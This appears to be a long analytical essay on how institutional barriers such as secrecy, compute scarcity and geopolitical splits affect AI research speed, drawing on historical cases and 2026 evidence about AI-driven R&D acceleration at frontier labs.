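Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could limit progress however well they are organised. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of released models. Companies cannot rely on small, cheap tests alone. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

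The answer depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers might choose their experiments so carefully that they need fewer of them. Or they might quickly generate more ideas than they can test, in which case extra researchers would add little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. This measures how strongly companies shift from researchers to computing power when researchers become relatively more expensive. An elasticity above 1 means one can replace the other fairly easily, while an elasticity near 0 means a company needs both in fixed proportions.

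Whitfill and Wu got both answers, depending on how they measured research compute. The elasticity was 2.58 when they used raw computing power and about zero when they used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its leading models. The results differ because computing power became cheaper relative to salaries, but leading models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive.

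The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, the ratio of research to training compute in 2024 was about nine to one. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

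Which institutional barriers matter most depends on which of the two answers is right. If experiments are the scarce input, wasting researchers' time does little harm as long as the best experiments still go ahead, but it is a serious loss when two companies secretly run the same large experiment. If thinking can replace experiments, hiring people with better ideas could speed up the field even without more chips.

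Suppose a barrier wasted 30% of researchers' time but none of their computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. They also point out that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of costs should match its effect on output, so 1% more research labour would produce about a third of a percent more research. If this held for larger changes, the barrier would reduce research output by about 11%. With an algorithmic factor of 3, ten years of progress would then take about six months longer. A barrier that also wasted 30% of experiments would cause the full 1.6-year delay.

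Some recent evidence counts against a severe shortage of experiments. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that extra research labour from AI systems has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without computing power becoming a bottleneck. The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and its interpretation is contested. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear later.

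Adding effort has diminishing returns in any case because researchers duplicate each other's work, which growth economists call "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this effect with an exponent, λ, on research output. If λ were 0.5, doubling research output would speed up progress by only 41%. Some duplication is unavoidable and some is due to secrecy, but no published estimate of λ separates the two.

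### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in a 2020 paper that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They compared industries' growth with the number of researchers who produced it, and found that productivity per researcher also typically fell in other fields as those fields matured.

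Genewein and colleagues also expect AI research to get harder, but argue that companies could add AI researchers much faster than human ones. Training a human researcher takes years. A company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips. At the current growth rate of effective compute, it could run 18 times as many copies at the same cost after a little over a year.

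That last figure is slightly optimistic, because part of the growth in effective compute comes from companies spending more. With better chips and algorithms alone, an 18-fold increase would take almost two years, still far less than the roughly four decades the chip industry took. The more serious limitation is that artificial researchers must still run experiments, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, 18 times as many researchers running the same number of large experiments would achieve little more than before.

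AI companies have also been rapidly adding human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. At that pace, an 18-fold increase takes about three or four years. Companies cannot keep growing this fast for long by hiring humans, which is one reason it matters whether AI systems can take over the work.

Falling research productivity also affects how much a barrier slows progress. The delay model assumes that a field which wastes 30% of its effort always improves its algorithms 30% more slowly. But if ideas get harder to find, an efficient field uses up the easy ones sooner than a wasteful one, so the gap between their rates of improvement should narrow.

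Suppose algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the total useful research done so far. This fits a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. A field that had always wasted 30% of its effort would then have algorithms 70% as efficient as they could have been. Since effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, the field would reach any given level of effective compute only about eight weeks late, and this delay would not grow.

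This is an inference from a simple growth model, and nobody has tested it on AI's institutions. It also depends on research effort continuing to grow rapidly. If effort stopped growing, the wasteful field would take 43% longer to make each further algorithmic improvement, as the original delay model assumes. But if AI research keeps growing as fast as it has, a 30% loss of efficiency would probably cause a delay of less than 1.6 years.

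### What if superintelligence needs a new paradigm?

Measures of efficiency compare two methods that can both do a task, so they reveal little about the discovery that made the task possible. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They warned that this figure might greatly understate progress. Matching AlexNet with much older methods could have taken an astronomical amount of computing power, so the work that led up to AlexNet may have saved far more than all the later improvements.

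A smaller version of this problem has already arisen with reasoning models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Someone who tracked only pretraining would have missed this gain, which equals about a year's growth in effective compute.

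Reasoning models still build on pretrained transformers. Genewein and colleagues use "paradigm shift" only for larger changes, such as completely new architectures or ways of training, and consider the effects of such changes nearly impossible to predict. If superintelligence requires one, the delay depends on when somebody finds the missing idea, and the 45% figure is almost no help in predicting that.

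Whether a broader community could find the idea sooner may depend on computing power. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might perform worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones. A university group testing such a method in small models would get a bad result and reasonably give up. The transformer was easier to spot, because even in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models it was several times more efficient than an LSTM. Reasoning may have been harder to spot. Ho thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, so a more open-minded field might have had the idea in 2019 and still been unable to show that it worked.

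## How long have similar barriers lasted, and are today's being removed?

Barriers between researchers usually rise and fall too gradually for anyone to measure how much they hinder research. Economists have found three exceptions: the break between hostile scientific camps in 1914, the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the West around 1992, and the opening of a field after its leading scientist dies. AI has its own case in neural networks, which most researchers abandoned twice before the method prevailed in 2012.

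### The split in science after 1914

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the damage from this split using papers from 160 leading journals and two censuses of the world's university professors, which helped identify where each author and cited author was based.

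World War I physically cut off the supply of research. Date stamps at Harvard's library show that one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1925. The boycott ended in June 1926, twelve years after the war began.

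Iaria and colleagues report that citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of domestic research, which rose at the same time. Because this measure includes the domestic rise, it can exceed 100%, and for the best 1% of enemy research the fall was 131%. Their estimates imply that the enemy camp's share of citations itself fell from about 26% before the war to an average of about 13% between then and 1930. Scientists kept citing the other side's prewar work, so they had probably lost access to new research rather than refused to cite it.

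The economists compared the output of scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad, such as American biochemists, with that of scientists who had relied on research at home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. War deaths do not explain the gap, and it remained when the economists excluded chemists, whom governments had recruited to develop poison gas. Scientists who depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the top 3%. Because the method compares two groups, it does not measure how much science as a whole slowed down.

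Citations recovered slowly after the boycott ended. From then until 1930, the shortfall was still about four fifths as large as it had been during the boycott.

Preprints still circulate between the United States and China, so their rivalry has not recreated the conditions of 1917. Company secrecy is a closer parallel because it hides some of the newest and best work, and losing access to that kind of research did the most harm after 1914. But this comparison is an inference, and researchers at each company still have access to their own company's discoveries.

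### The arrival of Soviet mathematicians

Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from the West for about seventy years. The authorities opened their foreign letters and required special permission to publish abroad. After 1936, when a political campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian.

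The two communities therefore specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) uses this difference as a natural experiment. When the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Americans who worked on Soviet specialities suddenly had many new colleagues and competitors, while others were hardly affected.

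The new competition hurt Americans who worked on similar problems. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose interests perfectly matched Soviet ones published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose interests were unrelated. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published. But very few people came close to a perfect match, and among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation with Soviet interests was only 0.09.

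The total number of papers published in American mathematics did not rise significantly. From 1992 to 1999, established Americans and the newcomers together published about 9,245 papers a year, compared with the 9,482 expected from the Americans' earlier record. The main reason seems to be that the number of research jobs barely changed. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle in, but all of them refused.

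AI companies have been hiring quickly, so newcomers with new ideas would displace fewer existing researchers. But if compute for experiments is scarce, researchers would have to compete for it much as the mathematicians competed for jobs.

Counting papers also misses some of the harm the isolation did. The statistician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The barrier had slowed his research and kept useful knowledge out of reach.

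Americans could have learned some of that knowledge earlier, because Western organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. Yet the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after the Soviet collapse. Even citations to papers from before 1990 rose about 40% above their earlier trend. Those papers hadn't changed, so Americans had probably overlooked them until they met people who could tell them what was worth reading. This is a reason to doubt that preprints can fully replace contact between Chinese and American AI researchers.

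### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A dominant figure can keep outsiders away from a field even without a political barrier. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new theory wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used software to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had worked, based on the content of papers. It then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived.

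After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase kept growing, and after five years it offset the decline. The extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and mostly came from people who had done little work in the subfield before. These newcomers worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere.

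Few of the dead scientists had directly controlled access to their fields. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on National Institutes of Health panels that judge grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge such eminent scientists. There is weaker evidence that they also stayed away after the death if the scientist's collaborators held influential positions.

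A death changed what outsiders studied more than how much they achieved. They published no more in total than before, so they must have done less work elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure. AI's structure is different because its most intimidating incumbents are companies with enormous computers. Companies have no retirement age, so waiting for them to leave the field could take much longer than Planck expected.

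### How long did neural networks wait?

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that could learn to classify patterns. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of perceptrons in 1969, and by the early 1970s most AI researchers had moved to symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts.

Historians disagree about whether the critics or the technology ended this first wave. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official story, in which the critique showed that researchers had to abandon neural networks, helped justify symbolic AI and its claim on resources. Yuxi Liu, in *The perceptron controversy*, blames technical limits that kept the networks from growing. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* points to both Minsky's criticism and cuts in government funding.

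Researchers mainly lacked a good way to train networks with several layers. Backpropagation provided one by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that researchers invented it several times in the 1970s and 1980s, but that it caught on only after a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues set off a new wave of enthusiasm. The repeated invention suggests that the idea was within reach and that too few people were paying attention. Paul Werbos had described how to train networks this way in 1974, so neglect may have delayed progress by about a decade.

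The second wait, from 1986 to 2012, is harder to blame on neglect. By the 1990s, most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, because it seemed unable to make good use of many layers. In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, a set of slides from 2015, Hinton lists what had really gone wrong:

- the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small;
- the computers were millions of times too slow;
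- researchers set the networks' starting values badly;
- they used the wrong mathematical function inside each artificial neuron.

Yann LeCun similarly told Communications of the ACM that the networks worked well with very fast machines and very large datasets, which had only recently become available.

Hinton's numbers are rough. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from a 2012 online course, Hinton said that computers had been thousands of times too slow, not millions, and datasets hundreds of times too small. The difference matters a great deal for how much of the wait was avoidable. Suppose the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every 18 months. The following dates are a simple calculation from that assumption:

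| How much too slow computers were in 1986 | Year an ordinary budget could buy enough | Year a budget 100 times larger could |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2001 | 1991 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2016 | 2006 |

Hardware was ready about eleven years before the breakthrough if we use the smaller number, but the field was slightly ahead of schedule if we use the larger one. Even in that case, more funding could have brought the breakthrough forward. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, so a budget 100 times larger would still have been modest compared with government spending on supercomputers.

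The lack of data was a firmer limit. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in a collection called ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li's team gathered the images from the web and paid people online to label them, which would have been close to impossible in 1990. Even with the web, Li's team still had to choose to build ImageNet at a time when most vision researchers were concentrating on better algorithms, so the shortage of data was partly a result of what the field valued.

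The last two items on Hinton's list were mistakes that a larger community might have corrected sooner. The better activation function outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Kunihiko Fukushima had used it in a neural network in 1969.

This evidence suggests that neglect accounts for perhaps five to ten of the 26 years between 1986 and 2012, and missing hardware and data for most of the rest. That estimate is a judgement, and it comes from a biased sample. People study the neglect of neural networks only because the networks eventually worked, and researchers have neglected many other ideas for good reason.

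Researchers changed their minds quickly once they had a clear result. In 2009, Hinton's group used a deep network to reduce errors on a standard speech-recognition test from 24.4% to 23.0%, which impressed specialists. At the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, while the next three teams had error rates between 26.1% and 27.0% with complicated, heavily hand-engineered systems. Within about two years, almost every serious competitor had switched to deep networks.

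It had taken little money to keep research on the idea going until then. A few university groups carried on through the 1990s and 2000s, and from 2004 a small programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio work together.

### Today's attempts to widen the field

Researchers who dissent from the language-model approach now have much more money than the neural-network minority ever had. Investors have put $3 billion into Sutskever's SSI and more than $1 billion into LeCun's AMI Labs. Li's World Labs, which models three-dimensional spaces, had raised $230 million by the time it launched publicly in 2024. None of these companies has yet produced a general system that rivals the leading language models.

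All three founders also helped bring about the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. Sutskever co-created AlexNet, Li's team built ImageNet, and LeCun developed the type of network that AlexNet used. Investors have backed people already known for having been right, which is sensible but does little for someone in Rosenblatt's position. They have also funded new kinds of neural network much more than alternatives to neural networks. Ndea, which Chollet and Knoop founded in 2025, moves a little further from the standard approach by combining neural networks with a search for short programs.

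Prizes can reach people whom investors have never heard of. The ARC Prize offered more than $1 million in 2024 and attracted about 1,400 teams to a previously obscure benchmark. During the contest, the best score on its hidden test puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, but nobody reached the 85% needed for the main prize. The contest also tried to reduce secrecy by paying only teams that published their code. This had mixed results, as Jack Cole's team, which had the best score, kept its code private and gave up its claim to the money.

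The prize probably did more to spread ideas than to produce the one that succeeded. Many teams adopted Cole's method of continued learning, but OpenAI's o3, which was not competing in the contest, was the first to pass 85%.

Public computing programmes address the other problem unknown researchers face, which is getting enough computing power. In 2023, a US government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource to give academics computing power and data. That is less than investors gave SSI alone. A smaller pilot, which the National Science Foundation began in January 2024, relies partly on computing power donated by companies and has supported hundreds of projects. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, in July 2025.

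A public machine like Isambard-AI can help academics discover an architecture as important as the transformer, but not test it at the largest scale. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, trained each model on a single machine with eight chips. Isambard-AI could run 681 experiments of that size at once, on much faster hardware. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 200,000 chips in a single data centre by 2025.

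The number of supported projects is also a poor measure of whether public computing makes the field less narrow. If academics use it mostly to adapt existing language models, it will produce more research but not many new directions. A better measure would be how many projects train a different kind of model from scratch. Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £42 million on a more targeted programme to develop new hardware that could make AI computing far cheaper. If it succeeds, it might help methods that run poorly on current chips.

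### An international laboratory

In 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that AI was stuck and needed an international laboratory like CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and its founding treaty requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory like it could reduce universities' shortage of computing power and the secrecy around large experiments.

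In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, likened the plan to CERN, but the gigafactories would be shared data centres for companies and researchers, not one laboratory with a common research programme. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot to pool resources for AI in science. RAISE is closer to Marcus's idea but much smaller than the gigafactory plan.

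According to Gallo and colleagues, the EU's strategy for AI in science is meant to cover its 27 members and 16 associated countries. It could therefore bring together Britain, Germany, France and Italy, which collaborate surprisingly little with one another. It would do less to reconnect Europe with China, since attempts to fund research jointly have had limited success.

A central laboratory might also narrow the field. Particle physicists broadly agree on which machine they need next, whereas the critics of AI research disagree about what is missing. If a single committee chose the research programme, it would probably favour directions that already had many supporters. A shared computer that gave small groups time to test different ideas would avoid some of this problem.

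China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is mainly about governance. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Gallo and colleagues describe it as China's attempt to lead the coordination of international AI regulation. It might improve research indirectly, by persuading governments to agree on common rules that make it easier for companies and universities to work together.

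In the 1920s, Allied scientists organised their boycott of German scientists through the International Research Council. When the council invited Germany to join in 1926, the German academies declined, though German scientists soon returned to conferences anyway. An AI organisation that only one bloc joined could similarly harden the division. Researchers could reconnect without any organisation if governments let them travel and work together.

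### What could lift the barriers now?

Contact between scientists reopened in 1926 because of a political settlement and around 1992 because of a political collapse. The United States and China have had neither, but AI researchers depend less on such a change than scientists did in the 1920s because they have preprints. Better relations between the governments would not end commercial secrecy, since companies also hide their methods from domestic competitors.

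New people are joining AI very quickly. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees are new by the end. But most recent arrivals learned the subject when language models already dominated it, so they may be less likely to know the alternatives than researchers who joined earlier. In the life sciences, the people who renewed a field after a leading scientist died were often experienced researchers from other fields rather than beginners, so hiring more graduates from the same programmes would not reproduce that effect.

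Cheaper computing helps, as it did before 2012. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year, a laboratory with a fixed budget can run experiments about eight times larger after five years. But if the computing power behind leading models keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be nearly 400 times larger by then. A new method might therefore work well enough to interest its inventor long before it can beat the best existing systems.

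A visible success would change the field fastest. AI companies and academics moved towards reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed that they worked, just as vision researchers had moved to deep networks after AlexNet. Researchers who follow the crowd can change direction within a year or two when they have a good reason. Producing the first convincing demonstration is slower, and nobody can predict how long it will take for an idea that does not yet work.

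For forecasts of superintelligence, how long past barriers lasted matters more than whether they eventually fell. By the earlier estimate, a field working at 70% efficiency would take about 11.6 years to make ten years' worth of progress. A barrier that lasted as long as the break of 1914 to 1926, about 12 years, would still be in place at the end of that period, so its removal would come too late to bring superintelligence forward. Lifting today's barriers could shorten a ten-year forecast only if they lifted sooner than that one did.

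## Can AI systems remove the barriers by doing the research?

Political and institutional change may come too late to affect when superintelligence arrives. AI systems could offer a quicker way around the barriers if they can do the research themselves, because what human researchers studied and which countries they can work with would matter less.

### How AI could get round narrowness and borders

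The burden of knowledge that pushes people to specialise affects a language model less, because the model, like every copy of it, is trained on text from many fields. A model trained on the Soviet journals might have ended Persi Diaconis's twenty-year search in an afternoon.

AI could also increase the amount of research on neglected ideas. Once a model can do useful research, a company with spare chips can run a thousand copies of it on an unfashionable method the same day, without any researcher having to risk a career on that method.

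National borders would matter less too. A company with a large AI workforce would need fewer visas and foreign partners. Its models could read Chinese papers as easily as English ones and redo some of the work that foreign laboratories keep secret. By the earlier rough calculation, losing access to all Chinese research for five years would delay the leading country by five to eleven months. The delay would be shorter if AI systems could replace most of that research, although the two research communities would stay just as divided.

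AI systems can remove the barriers only under conditions that may not hold. A model can process two literatures without connecting them. A thousand copies of a model need compute for experiments to test their ideas. A company also has to choose to allocate scarce chips to an unfashionable method, and it still faces the same incentives as before.

Faster research alone does not change those incentives. In the example based on Acemoglu's model, an inventor who improved the neglected technology had an 11% chance of still holding the latest version when the field switched to it ten years later. If AI doubled the speed of everything, the switch would come after five years, but rivals would also replace inventions twice as fast, so the inventor's chance would still be 11%.

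### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good place to look for ideas that human experts missed, because a computer can check proofs. AI systems settled several famous problems in autumn 2026, and three of them provide different evidence about where the ideas came from.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). One agent running continuously would have needed about a hundred years to do as much work. This is strong evidence that a company can assemble a huge research workforce quickly.

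OpenAI's solution is weaker evidence of originality, because people may have supplied the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which relied heavily on AI and did not need the outside force that OpenAI's solution assumed.

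The Unique Games Conjecture is a better example of AI supplying the idea. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which roughly means that there is probably no efficient way to do it. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

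In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether every operator of a certain kind maps some smaller space into itself. The model built a counterexample, which Anthropic's researchers confirmed. The paper is only five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Its length suggests that specialists had overlooked something, although the idea behind a short proof may still be very hard to find.

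So AI systems can find ideas that experts lacked. It is less clear whether they can combine distant disciplines, since a new construction in complexity theory need not draw on other fields. Mathematics also suits this kind of search because agents can cheaply try thousands of strange ideas and discard the failures, whereas testing a strange idea for training an AI system may require a large, expensive experiment.

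### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

The most direct evidence about AI research itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

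The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

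People outside the company see slightly less of the acceleration because some of the models behind it are unreleased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to argue for much earlier forecasts. It surprised them because, less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had shown less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November 2026.

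People still do the most important work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration therefore mostly shows AI helping people pursue the research directions they have chosen. It is not evidence that AI has broadened the range of directions, and benchmark scores could rise twice as fast even as that range shrank.

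Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. Those ratings could easily be wrong about the exact share, but the increase is so large that some of it is probably real. The figure is compatible with METR's finding if Claude mostly leads smaller or more routine projects.

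Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the company's overall pace of progress, which the company can meet by observing the doubling or by expecting it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an earlier warning threshold.

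### The evidence Anthropic withheld

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion or most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

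A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but will not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

There are reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

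The redactions are an example of an institutional barrier. Anthropic says it made them because the information could accelerate other developers, which implies that withholding it slows those developers down. If AI makes each good research idea more productive, companies may have even more reason to keep their ideas secret.

OpenAI, by contrast, published its record of pretraining loss, which shows the company's progress but not how competitors could match it. Pachocki wrote that the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

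### How much of the speed-up is AI?

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he explains why he came to find them less convincing. One objection is that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but did not publicly rule out faster growth in the compute used to test ideas.

Tadepalli relies on a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

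software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

In this model, doubling experimental compute relative to its usual trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That is 31% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, more than the 20% that METR's guess leaves for all causes other than AI combined.

Anthropic would also have had a good reason to add experimental compute, because each extra experiment becomes more valuable if AI lets researchers produce more ideas. Tadepalli calculates in a follow-up from 28 November, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A rough check gives a similar answer. If labour and experimental compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

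This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, and a chip shortage may have kept Anthropic from buying as much experimental compute as it wanted. If the company bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the speed-up. The distinction between direct and indirect causes matters more for the future, because a speed-up that depends on ever more experimental compute will slow when growth in the chip supply slows.

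Another objection is that researchers would have to be implausibly productive. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains why a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in labour:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If training compute keeps to its trend, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute keeps to its trend, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this at about 4 to 9 times.
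3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is 10 times.

The growth factors from earlier give a similar result for step 1. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year and total effective compute grows 11.25-fold, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast, in logarithmic terms, to double the total rate on their own. If algorithms normally improve sixfold a year, they would have to improve 2.7 times as fast.

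A tenfold increase matches what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and in October the reported speed-up reached 12 times. But Tadepalli shows that even a sevenfold speed-up has strange implications. In Greenblatt's model, losing a sevenfold gain in labour is as bad as cutting experimental compute by a factor of 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. The model therefore implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best AI models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing those models.

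When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant and the survey leaves out what AI had contributed by then. The survey also covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than the survey implies, but not by much.

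Another estimate is based on how much code researchers write. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), in a personal view that some colleagues dispute, assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. On that assumption, if code output rises 8-fold and AI helps with nothing else, research output per person is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. Kwa lowered his estimate to about 2.5 to allow for AI helping less with the most important code.

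| Evidence | Speed-up of researchers' work | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
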